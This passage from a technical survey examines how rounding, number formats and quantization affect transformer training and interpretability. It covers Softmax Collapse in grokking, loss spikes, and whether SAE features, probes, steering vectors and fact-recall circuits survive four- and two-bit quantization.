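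*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) gives a competing account, which attributes the outliers to token frequency. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a high correlation between the size of the outliers and how often a token occurred in training. Both accounts could be true, since token frequency might explain why the model needs a large value and Adam might explain why that value ends up in one coordinate.

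The coordinates also seem to have some meaning beyond a few huge values. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models from six families. They matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences, excluding tokens with exceptionally large activations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own coordinates did better in all 12 pairs of models. Matching coordinates to linguistic features and to recordings of human brain activity gave similar results. However, the best rotation they could find always outperformed the models' own coordinates, usually by a lot.

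In five sizes of Pythia, de Varda and colleagues found almost no advantage for the original coordinates before training (0.003, not statistically significant) and a larger one after training (0.014). This is consistent with their suggestion that Adam causes the advantage, but they didn't compare optimizers.

Whether coordinate 381 of the residual stream encodes a certain concept therefore depends partly on the optimizer. In a rotated copy of the network that gives the same answers, that coordinate would no longer encode the concept, but the correspondingly rotated direction would. Single coordinates are worth examining because they are slightly more informative than random directions, but other directions are usually much more informative.

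### How rounding stops learning

Rounding has a much clearer role in research on grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones correctly. Interpretability researchers study it because the tasks are small enough that they can reverse-engineer the network's solution.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses addition modulo 113, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The main experiments trained a small network on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Networks grok this task with weight decay, but without it they usually memorise the training pairs and never improve on the rest.

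The problem is in the loss calculation. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the loss for each score is the answer's probability p minus its target probability. This is p − 1 for the correct answer and p for every wrong answer, and the gradients sum to zero.

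*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of three answers with scores of 9, −9 and −9, where the first is correct. Standard software subtracts the largest score from all three to prevent overflow, so the sum of the exponentials is 1 + e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.00000003. The next FP32 number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so the sum rounds to 1. The correct answer then gets a probability of exactly 1, the loss is 0, and the correct answer's gradient is 0 instead of −0.00000003. The wrong answers keep their gradients of about 0.000000015 each, because the program never adds them to 1.

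Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. It happens when the correct answer's lead over the combined wrong answers exceeds the number of mantissa bits plus one, multiplied by log 2. Barron and colleagues give this threshold as about 5.5 in BF16, 16.6 in FP32 and 36.7 in FP64, the 64-bit format. In BF16, the model reaches the threshold when it assigns the correct answer a probability of only about 99.6%. This is a good reason to compute the loss in FP32 even when the rest of the model runs in BF16.

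Prieto and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that the collapse prevents grokking. With somewhat more training data, networks started to generalise without weight decay, then stopped abruptly when the collapse began. They stopped earlier in FP32 than in FP64, and earlier still in FP16. When the researchers set the correct answer's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

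They also replaced the softmax with a function they call StableMax, which uses

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

in place of the exponential. The scores 9, −9 and −9 become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer gets a probability of 98% and its gradient doesn't vanish. Networks trained with StableMax grokked without weight decay on all the standard tasks that the researchers tried. But StableMax defines a different loss, so it could also help for reasons unrelated to rounding.

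In a cleaner test, Barron and colleagues kept the softmax but rearranged the calculation so that it never adds a small number to 1, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the standard calculation reached an average test accuracy of 94.3% in FP32 and 93.3% in BF16, while the rearranged one reached 100.0% in both. On a harder task without weight decay, the standard FP32 network reached 61% and then fell to 23% when it hit the threshold, while the rearranged version continued to 85%.

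Rounding explains only part of grokking. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network answers every training example correctly, its gradients mostly point in the direction that scales up all its scores. Doubling the scores changes none of the answers, but it raises the network's confidence and so lowers the loss. This scaling explains why generalisation is delayed, and it would happen in exact arithmetic too. Rounding matters later, once the scores are so large that the softmax collapses.

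Their remedy is an optimizer called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, 0), the part along the weights is (0.36, 0.48), and ⊥Grad keeps (0.64, −0.48). With this change, SGD reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without an initial period of memorisation. Weight decay counters the same growth by shrinking the weights, which may be why it induces grokking so reliably.

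### Sudden spikes in the loss

Nanda and colleagues (2023) had earlier connected softmax to rounding when they reverse-engineered a transformer that had grokked modular addition. Some networks of this kind have "slingshots", in which the training loss stays near zero for a long time and then suddenly spikes. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the limited precision of log-softmax, the logarithm of the softmax probabilities, caused the spikes. Lower precision made the spikes worse, and the researchers computed the loss in FP64 to avoid them.

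With two answers and scores of 0 and 17, the correct gradient is about 0.00000004 and FP32 gives 0. Errors this small matter because Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients. This divisor shrinks during a long stretch of near-zero gradients. When the lead on a few examples falls back below the threshold, their gradients suddenly return, and Adam takes a very large step. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, calculate that these steps should be about 0.0004 per weight, compared with about 0.00001 before a spike. The actual updates clustered around 0.0004, and the network's predictions became almost random.

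Liu and colleagues also explain why the examples fall back below the threshold. When the correct answer's gradient disappears, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, so the average of the final layer's weights begins to drift. The drift pushes the activations feeding into that layer in the opposite direction, which speeds up the drift. The spikes disappeared when the researchers forced the gradients to sum to zero, and also when they kept the network's weights in FP32 and moved only the loss calculation to FP64. Barron's fix eliminated the spikes without higher precision. Together, these results leave little doubt that rounding in the loss causes the spikes.

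Rounding sometimes helped. On modular division, Liu and colleagues found that each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Barron and colleagues suggest that the spikes act as an accidental reduction in the learning rate in networks with layer normalisation and no weight decay. With weight decay, the spikes only slowed grokking and made the results worse.

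Adam's ε can also determine whether rounding affects training in these networks. Barron and colleagues show that, with weight decay, the correct answer's lead stops growing at about log(1/ε). At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this limit is 18.4, just above the FP32 threshold of 16.6. At 10⁻⁷, the limit is 16.1, below the threshold, and the network settles down without spiking.

### From small networks to language models

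Barron and colleagues say that such extreme confidence is uncommon in standard large-scale training, but it does occur. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model on web text without weight decay. About 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each training step had a loss of exactly zero. Many came from predictable phrases such as "example.org". There were no visible spikes, probably because the other tokens still supplied normal gradients.

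When Liu and colleagues computed the loss in FP64, the model's scores grew faster, the opposite of what happened in their image classifiers. After 100,000 steps, the mean score was 498, compared with 183 in FP32. They attribute this to the uneven frequency of words, which pushes the final layer in a direction that partly opposes the drift from rounding. The format of the loss calculation changed the trained model, but larger scores don't necessarily mean that the model learned different features or circuits, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare those.

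Rounding can also change a network during training when the true gradient is zero. In distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher's probabilities. Barron and colleagues started the student as an exact copy of the teacher, so the true gradient was zero. But the software calculated the student's and teacher's probabilities in slightly different ways, and in BF16 this left a gradient of about 0.001. Adam amplified that gradient until the student drifted away from the teacher and lost test accuracy.

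### What would settle the matter for large models

These experiments concern three different claims: that a trained model uses rounding to compute its answers, that rounding affected what the model learned, and that some other implementation choice, such as the optimizer, affected what it learned. Softmax Collapse supports only the second. It happens in the loss calculation, which isn't part of the finished network, so rounding could affect a network's training even if the finished network runs well in exact arithmetic.

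If a model uses rounding to compute, both more exact arithmetic and a random rotation built into its weights should make it worse. Elhage and colleagues found that rotation had almost no effect on the average loss of one 200-million-parameter model. This may not hold for larger models, since He and colleagues found far more extreme outliers in their 7-billion-parameter model than in their smaller ones. Researchers could repeat the test on large open models with little compute, since it requires no training. They would run each model in its usual format, in FP64 and under many rotations, and compare the changes in each token's probability with the noise floor. A difference alone wouldn't show that the model uses rounding, since rotation can also expose it to new rounding errors. A consistent loss of accuracy in FP64 would be much harder to explain any other way. In integer formats, rotation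 often helps, and some quantization methods use it to spread out the outliers.

To find out whether rounding affected what a large model learned, we would need to train it twice with the same initial weights, data and optimizer, and change only the arithmetic. Tiny differences grow during training, so the two models would never be identical. We would need to check whether they differ more than two models trained in the same arithmetic from different random seeds. Barron's rearranged loss adds almost no overhead, so any laboratory that already trains several copies of a model could run this experiment. It would test only the loss calculation, though, and rounding can affect training elsewhere, as when BF16 discards small weight updates in reinforcement learning.

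For the optimizer, the equivalent experiment is to train the same model with Adam and with a rotated optimizer such as SOAP, and compare them at equal loss. He and colleagues have done this at about 130 million parameters, and leave larger models to future work. They measured outliers, but interpretability researchers would also want to know whether both models contain the same features and circuits. If they do, and only the directions differ, most explanations in terms of features would hold for both. If the features differ, an explanation of one model may be wrong about the other even though they predict text equally well.

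## Whether features found at full precision survive quantization

Duan tested whether SAE features found in a full-precision model still respond to the same text after quantization. At six bits, about half of the features in Gemma-2-2B did. Probes and steering vectors, which also depend on directions in the activations, have transferred between precisions much better. The results differ partly because researchers define survival differently and partly because they look at different features.

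### One frozen SAE, two copies of a model

Duan studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger, using a public SAE for each. Duan ran Wikipedia text through each model at FP16, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma, and recorded how strongly each SAE feature activated on each token. Duan then rounded the weights and repeated the measurement with the same tokens and SAE, so any difference came from the rounding.

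Let x_t be a feature's activation at token t in the FP16 model, and y_t its activation in the rounded model. The feature's score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

c = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all tokens. Duan classifies a feature as survived if c is above 0.9, degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if c is below 0.5.

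Suppose a strong feature has activations of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 8 on five tokens, and rounding turns them into 0, 1, 3, 0 and 7. The correlation between the original and rounded activations is 0.99. Adding the same errors to a weak feature with activations of 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, −0.5, 0 and 0. SAE activations can't be negative, so the −0.5 becomes 0, and the feature is now active only on a token where it was originally inactive. The correlation falls to about −0.38.

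The score also misses uniform changes in scale. If rounding halved every activation of a feature, the correlation would still be 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed activation could stop working.

| Weights | Pythia-70M: survived | damaged | change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived | damaged | change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 0.0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% | +2.6% |
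| INT7 | 86.3% | 0.0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0.0% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0.0% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

The features that don't survive at INT6 are mostly blurred rather than lost. In Gemma, none of them fell below 0.5.

These percentages cover only features that fire on more than one token in 1,000, which leaves 5,688 of Pythia's 32,768 features and 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384. A researcher who cares about a feature for a rare and dangerous topic would have to test it separately, on text chosen to activate it.

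### Which features fail

As the worked example suggests, stronger features are more likely to survive quantization. Duan sorted the features by their highest activation in the FP16 model. At INT6, 13% of the weakest quarter and 96% of the strongest quarter survived in Pythia, compared with 5% and 92% in Gemma.

Duan also fitted a logistic regression that predicts survival from four statistics of the FP16 model: how rarely a feature fires, its average activation, its peak, and the ratio of peak to average. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the regression ranks the survivor higher 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma. A researcher could therefore guess fairly well which features are at risk without quantizing anything. But the regression can't be used to tell which statistic matters most. On the logarithmic scale that Duan uses, the ratio is exactly the peak minus the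 average, so many different sets of coefficients give the same predictions.

Removing weights harms nearly the same features as rounding them. Duan deleted the smallest 16–18% of the weights, enough to bring perplexity close to its INT6 level, and compared the features that failed under pruning with those that failed under rounding. Of the features that failed under either method, 86% failed under both in Pythia and 79% in Gemma. If the two methods had harmed features independently, the overlaps would have been about 24% and 37%. In Gemma, pruning harmed more features (61.4%) than rounding did (48.7%), so 79% is nearly the highest possible overlap, and practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

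Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, had already found that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones, a pattern similar to the one Duan found with a different method. They trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for features whose directions matched those in the original model. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of its weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.

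The simplest explanation is that compression adds noise, which obscures weak features. If so, the damage has little to do with quantization in particular. Random noise of the same size should harm the same features, but neither paper includes that control.

### How much the survival figures can bear

The headline survival rates depend heavily on the correlation cutoff. At INT6, Pythia's survival rate is 80% with a cutoff of 0.80, 62% at 0.90 and 44% at 0.95. Gemma's median correlation at INT6 is 0.903, so at least half of its features pass at 0.90, but a slightly stricter cutoff would make the result look considerably worse. The 0.90 cutoff is arbitrary, since Duan's experiment isn't tied to a particular use of the features that could determine how much change is acceptable.

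The measurement seems reliable. Comparing the FP16 model with itself gave a correlation of 1 to six decimal places, and Pythia's INT6 survival rate stayed between 60.7% and 64.4% when Duan varied the amount of text or the sample. The self-comparison rules out mistakes in the code, but it doesn't measure the noise from changing the batch size or the kernels. That noise is probably too small to matter at INT6. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found that changing the batch size moved the FP16 activations of two 8-billion-parameter models by only 0.13–0.17% of their length.

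Feature survival depends heavily on the layer. Duan's main Pythia results come from layer 4, where 62.4% of the features survived INT6 and 38.0% survived INT5. At layer 2, 99.95% survived INT6 and 94.7% survived INT5. Duan describes the result as not specific to one layer, and survival does decline at both layers as precision falls, but someone who tested only layer 2 would have concluded that six-bit rounding is harmless. Layer 4 may lose more features because its activations have passed through more rounded layers and collected more error, or because the SAE for layer 2 has stronger features.

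Duan's simulated round-to-nearest scheme resembles common practice at eight bits but not at four. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) uses the same per-channel rounding and notes that it matches LLM.int8(), a widely used eight-bit method. Common four-bit methods such as GPTQ and AWQ instead use sample data to repair some of the rounding error. Plain INT4 rounding raised Pythia's perplexity almost fivefold, which would make the model useless. Duan's INT4 survival rates therefore probably greatly understate how many features survive in the four-bit models people actually run.

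Some official low-bit models are trained further, not just rounded. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google made its quantized versions by training the model for about 5,000 more steps with quantization in place, using the original model's probabilities as the target. That training preserves the outputs but could change the features, and neither Duan nor Borobia and colleagues tested a model made this way.

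**The perplexity.** Duan's most striking claim is that INT7 improved Gemma's perplexity while 18.7% of its features fell below the cutoff. But the full-precision model was doing very badly to begin with. Its perplexity was 458.5, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.2%. Pythia-70M scored 67.8 in the same kind of test, although it is far smaller. (The two models split text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

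Duan's main test splits the text into blocks of 256 tokens and resets the context at each one. Using a sliding window of 2,048 tokens instead lowered Gemma's perplexity from 458.5 to 46.4, which is closer to what other researchers get. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports about 60 for Gemma 3 4B on similar text and about 11 for Qwen3.5 4B. Gemma models may therefore be poor at predicting Wikipedia, but the 458.5 seems to result from how the model was run. Borobia and colleagues got 410 for the same model and called it anomalously high.

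The improvement at INT7 is reproducible, since it appeared in both tests and in five separate samples of text. But it is weak evidence that INT7 did the model no harm, because rounding could lower the perplexity of a model that is often confidently wrong just by making it less confident. The feature activations also came from the setup that produced a perplexity of 458.5, and a model that predicts this badly may not be using its features normally.

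Duan's broader point, that perplexity can miss changes to features, doesn't depend on the Gemma result. At INT7, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of its features dropped below 0.9.

### Whether the lost features mattered

Correlation can show that a feature responds differently after rounding, but not whether the model uses it differently. Duan ran no interventions and names them as the next step. Borobia and colleagues ran one for pruning. They took the 100 features whose directions matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst, set each one to zero in turn, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and the new ones. The two groups had almost the same effect, with averages of 0.695 and 0.696 in the unpruned Gemma 3 1B and a gap of at most 1.2% in any model. They conclude that a feature's survival does not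 indicate its importance.

To remove a feature in this test, Borobia and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, minus that feature. In the unpruned models, the reconstruction missed 36–41% of the variance. If they compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests, most of the divergence would come from reconstruction error. That error is the same whichever feature is removed, so any two groups of features would look alike. A better baseline would be the model running on the full reconstruction. Until someone repeats the test with that baseline, it's unclear whether the model relies on the features that fail under compression.

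### A changed model or a reader that no longer fits

A frozen SAE has another limitation. Suppose rounding slightly tilts the direction along which Gemma represents Texas. The model may distinguish Texas from other states as well as before, but the SAE still uses the old direction, so its Texas feature becomes noisier. The correlation falls just as it would if the model had become worse at recognising Texas, so the drop alone doesn't show whether we need a new SAE or a new explanation of the model.

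Measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the activations doesn't resolve this. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, applied Google's public SAEs to Gemma 3 4B and 12B in BF16 and after real eight-bit and four-bit quantization. It measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. For the 4B model, FVU was 0.0035 in BF16 and 0.0038 at both lower precisions. For the 12B model, it was 0.0042 in BF16, 0.0041 at eight bits and 0.0044 at four bits. Quantization changed the activations by more than the SAE's own error, so FVU didn't stay flat simply because the activations were unchanged. The post describes this as encouraging, but notes that good reconstruction is only a prerequisite and that it didn't compare the features themselves.

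FVU is a poor measure of whether weak features, the ones at risk, survive quantization. If the strong and weak features in the worked example point in perpendicular directions, the weak one accounts for about 1.5% of their combined variance, so an SAE could lose it completely and the FVU would barely change. The SAE might also reproduce the same activations with a different set of features, which FVU would not detect.

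An SAE can still reconstruct a model's activations well after the model has stopped working. Borobia and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, a method that spares weights with large values and large inputs. Perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, so the model could hardly predict text. Google's SAE, trained on the intact model, still had an FVU of only 0.024 on the pruned model, compared with 0.011 before. It seems more reasonable to conclude from this that FVU can't distinguish a working model from a broken one than to conclude, as Borobia and colleagues do, that people can keep using existing SAEs on models pruned this way.

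Training a new SAE on the compressed model and comparing it with the old one is a poor way to check whether the old one still fits, because SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds already share few features. Linear classifiers avoid this problem. *ApexQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing image models, scores each compressed model with two versions of a linear classifier that reads its activations, one fitted on the full-precision model and never changed, and the other refitted at every level of compression. If only the frozen classifier fails, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the model has probably lost it, at least in any form a linear classifier can read.

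### Probes and steering vectors

Language-model researchers use the same kind of classifier, called a probe. Developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed models, for example to flag misuse, because probes reuse activations the model already computes. Khatri trained 768 probes to detect spam or the sentiment of a review from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each probe was trained on activations from one number format and batch size, then tested, unchanged, on activations from others.

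Switching between FP32, BF16 and FP16 changed only 0.076% of individual probe verdicts at the end of the prompt, and accuracy there never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. On text the model was generating, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the model had written something different. The rate was 0.12–0.15% where the generated tokens matched and 12.9% where they didn't. A frozen probe therefore gives nearly the same results on the same input in all three formats, as long as the format can hold the activations. Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed in FP16, leaving no valid numbers at three of the four layers tested.

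Khatri changed the floating-point format but didn't test INT8 or INT4, where rounding errors are larger. The evidence for INT8 and INT4 comes from steering vectors. To make one, a researcher averages the activations on each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative statements, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the difference to the activations while the model runs makes its output more like one of the two sets.

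Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted steering vectors separately from FP16, INT8 and NF4 (four-bit) versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarity with the FP16 vectors, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.989–0.998 for INT8 and 0.945–0.990 for NF4. At 0.945, an FP16 vector's component perpendicular to the NF4 vector is about a third of the FP16 vector's length. When they steered sentiment by the same amount at each precision, the INT8 models lost about as much accuracy on maths problems as the FP16 models did. The NF4 results were too uncertain to tell whether the loss differed.

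However, quantization can make a model perform worse even when it preserves a direction. NF4 cut Mistral-7B's unsteered accuracy on the maths problems from 54.5% to 36.5%, but its steering vectors hardly changed direction. In Duan's INT7 models, many features changed, but perplexity was barely worse or even better.

Bhandari and Wade made each model's vector from its own activations, so they didn't test whether a vector found at full precision still works after quantization. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?*, using BF16 as full precision and NF4 as the quantized format. To make Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B write less toxic text, Makarov used maps that generalise a steering vector by pushing tokens in somewhat different directions depending on their activations. Makarov then compared maps fitted on the BF16 model with maps refitted on the NF4 model.

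The transferred maps never left significantly more toxicity than the refitted ones, but the data don't rule out a small increase, of up to 14% of the toxicity that remains after steering with a single ordinary vector. Refitting on the NF4 model shifted the maps' average push by 11–13% of its length, about as much as it shifted an ordinary steering vector. For one unstable type of map, changing only the random seed used for fitting shifted the average push as much.

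These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. A steering vector averages over thousands of texts that a researcher chose because they differ strongly in one respect, and a probe learns from labelled examples of something the model represents clearly. Both resemble the strongest quarter of SAE features, more than 90% of which survived even plain six-bit rounding. An SAE also has thousands of weak features that nobody selected, and those account for most of the losses. The steering and probe results therefore don't extend to explanations that rely on weak features.

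### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The missing experiment would test the same features with a frozen reader, a refitted reader and an intervention, in quantized models that people use. It would use a few hundred features, both strong and weak, whose meaning can be checked without the SAE, such as a Texas feature that can be checked by whether the text is about Texas. The full-precision model should predict the test text well, unlike in the setup that gave Gemma a perplexity of 458.5. The quantized versions should include LLM.int8(), NF4, GPTQ and a model trained with quantization in place.

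For each feature and each version of the model, the researchers would measure how well three detectors identify the concept: the original SAE feature, a probe trained on the full-precision activations, and the same probe retrained on the quantized ones. If the SAE feature fails and the retrained probe works, the quantized model still represents the concept and the SAE needs replacing. They would then suppress or amplify the original direction in both versions and compare how the answers change, as in the California swap. The baseline should also include the SAE's reconstruction error so that the error cancels out.

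The three views predict different results. People who think explanations can ignore implementation should expect the interventions to work equally well in both versions, except perhaps for features that hardly affected the output. People who think implementation matters to explanations should expect some strong, influential features to lose their effect even though perplexity looks normal. On the third view, the answer depends on the tolerance chosen, such as requiring an intervention to keep 90% of its effect.

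Adding random noise as large as the quantization error to the full-precision activations would show whether the quantizer matters beyond the size of its error. If the same features failed under noise as under quantization, researchers could estimate the losses for each new format from the size of its error and the strength of each feature, without repeating the whole experiment.

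## Whether circuits keep working when precision drops

The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas describes a sequence of steps inside the network. Rounding could preserve those steps but make the features involved noisier. It could also leave the strongest features readable but break the components that pass them on. The correlations that Duan measured can't distinguish these cases, but patching and ablation can, at least partly, because they show which activations the answer depends on.

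No published study seems to have extracted a complete circuit from the same model at several precisions. The closest work tests parts of a circuit. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues traced how models recall facts at 16, four and two bits, and concluded that the four-bit and two-bit models fail in different ways.

### Recalling a fact at four bits and at two

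Zhou and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B. They quantized its weights with GPTQ, which rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. Each group of 128 weights had its own step size. They tested 39 kinds of fact, using prompts such as "The capital of [X] is".

When Llama was rounded from FP16 to four bits, it lost 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had gotten right, or about 27%. The loss was about 12% in Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The right answer usually stayed among the four-bit Llama's top five candidates. At two bits, accuracy fell to zero, the right answer typically ranked in the thousands, and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

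Most of the analysis covers facts the four-bit model got wrong, which is a hard test of whether the route survives. Zhou and colleagues ran the FP16 and quantized models on the same prompt, then patched the quantized model by replacing its residual stream at one layer and token with the FP16 version. At four bits, the right answer's probability rose most when they patched early layers at the last token of the subject ("Texas" in "The capital of Texas is"). Every later layer still used four-bit weights, so the rest of the route could use a clean signal. At two bits, patching the subject had almost no effect.

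They also zero-ablated the stream at one layer and token at a time and measured how much the right answer's probability fell. The four-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the FP16 model, even for questions it got wrong, though the effects were weaker. The two-bit model showed no concentrated pattern.

The ablation result is weak evidence about the two-bit model. The right answer's probability was already close to zero, so ablation could hardly lower it, whatever the model was doing internally. The patching result is stronger evidence because a probability near zero has room to rise. But patching could still miss a partial recovery, since moving the right answer from rank 5,000 to rank 50 might barely change its probability.

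### What the components still do

Zhou and colleagues then compared the components of each quantized model with those of the FP16 model. An MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers computed from its input. One acts as a gate, letting the other through when the gate is positive and mostly blocking it when the gate is negative, so a rounding error that flips the gate's sign can switch the neuron on or off. The table gives the results for the last subject token on the questions the four-bit Llama got wrong.

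| Comparison with the FP16 model | Four bits | Two bits |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gates with the wrong sign | few | more than 30% |
| Overlap of the 1% most active neurons | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Similarity of the main activation directions | above 0.8 | near 0 |
| Alignment of the error with the original signal | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At an overlap of 0.1, the two lists share about 18% of their neurons. For the last two rows, Zhou and colleagues found the 50 directions along which the activations varied most, which covered more than 90% of the variation. The similarity is the average squared cosine between two such sets of directions. It is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

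On this evidence, the paper distinguishes signal degradation, where the model computes in much the same way but with less precise information, from computation collapse, where key components stop working and the information disappears in the early layers. Attention also fits this distinction. The four-bit model's attention was only slightly more spread out than the FP16 model's, whereas the two-bit model's attention did not concentrate on particular tokens in any layer.

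Calling the four-bit model "largely intact" is generous. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the part of an MLP output perpendicular to the original direction is three-quarters as long as the part along it. The neurons may be the right ones, but their combined output is noticeably different.

A degraded model can also fail at most multi-step problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps, Llama scored 56.8% in FP16, 51.3% at four bits and 10.2% at three. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell less, from 63.4% in FP16 to 49.1% at three bits. Zhou and colleagues class the three-bit model as degraded because its main activation directions partly recover in deeper layers. Small errors probably accumulate over a chain of reasoning, so a partly intact circuit for one step is weak evidence that the whole answer will be right.

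### Why the direction of the error matters

An error does the most harm along the directions that later components read. Suppose a component outputs "Austin" when the first of two coordinates is positive and "Sacramento" when it is negative. Texas is stored as (2, 0) and California as (−2, 0). An error of (0, 3) moves Texas to (2, 3), and the output is still "Austin". An error of (−3, 0) has the same length but moves Texas to (−1, 0), which changes the output to "Sacramento". The main directions of the activations are those along which they vary most between questions, so they are likely to include the ones that separate one answer from another.

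Zhou and colleagues argue that the two-bit error interferes with these directions while the four-bit error resembles random noise, but neither claim is quite right. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so 50 random directions would have an alignment with the signal of only about 50/4,096, or 0.012. The four-bit alignment of 0.3 is about 25 times higher.

At two bits, high alignment follows almost automatically from the collapse. The error is the quantized activation minus the original, so if the quantized activation retains nothing of the original, the error contains the whole original signal with its sign flipped. The alignment of 0.8 therefore confirms that the signal is gone, but not why.

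A better test keeps the size of the error fixed and changes its structure. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) did this for activations rather than weights in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. In their four-bit scheme, each token's largest activation sets its step size, so a single outlier can cause many smaller values to be rounded to zero. The error on each of those coordinates is exactly the negative of the original value. They compared the real error with random noise of the same size, and with a version that kept the size of every error but randomised its sign.

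Both substitutes did much less damage than the real rounding error to tasks that rely on information in the prompt. Quantizing the residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B to two bits at a single block cut its accuracy at copying a repeated pattern to 8.6%, while noise of the same size left it at 86.8%. Applying a full rotation before rounding, to spread out the outliers, made the real error behave much more like noise. On two of the five models, though, noise still reproduced only 55–78% of the damage to retrieving items from the prompt.

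So the size of a rounding error isn't enough to predict whether a circuit will survive it.

### Repairing the damage

If four-bit rounding only weakens a signal, restoring precision where the error enters should recover the lost answers. Zhou and colleagues located where the error enters by quantizing the network progressively from the first layer. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few layers in Llama and Mistral but declined smoothly in Qwen and Gemma.

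Their repair has two stages. First, they kept the first two layers of Llama and Mistral at eight bits and protected weights with high kurtosis in Qwen and Gemma, averaging 4.1 to 4.25 bits per weight. Then they found the layer where the model was most confident and multiplied that layer's output scores by a factor between 2 and 9, so that the answer wasn't lost in the last layers.

| Model | Failed facts recovered by protecting weights | Recovered after also amplifying scores |
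|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

These figures overstate the benefit of the repair. They cover only facts that the four-bit model got wrong, so accuracy starts at 0% and any change to the model can only raise it. When the researchers used AWQ instead of GPTQ, the four-bit copy of Llama got 28.2% of the same facts right without any repair. Some of the failures were evidently close calls that different rounding would have reversed. The recovery rates also don't measure how many correct answers the repair made wrong.

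At two bits, protection and a more advanced correction method both failed. With all other layers in FP16, quantizing Llama's first layer to two bits cut accuracy on the robust facts from 100% to 65.5%, and quantizing the first six cut it to 2.5%. When clean activations were fed into two-bit layers, similarity to the FP16 model still collapsed as soon as the signal entered them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that collapse can't be repaired without further training.

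That conclusion seems too strong. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) also rounds most weights to two bits with GPTQ, without retraining, but keeps a small share of individual weights in 16 bits. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at an average of 2.1 bits, this method scored 49.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 26.8% for plain two-bit GPTQ and 66.5% for the unquantized model. On GSM8K, the scores were 36.1%, 2.9% and 73.5%, respectively. These results show that a two-bit model's failure can depend on a tiny fraction of its weights. They don't show that the fact-recall route came back, because the model and tasks differ from those of Zhou and colleagues.

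### Circuits as a guide to where precision matters

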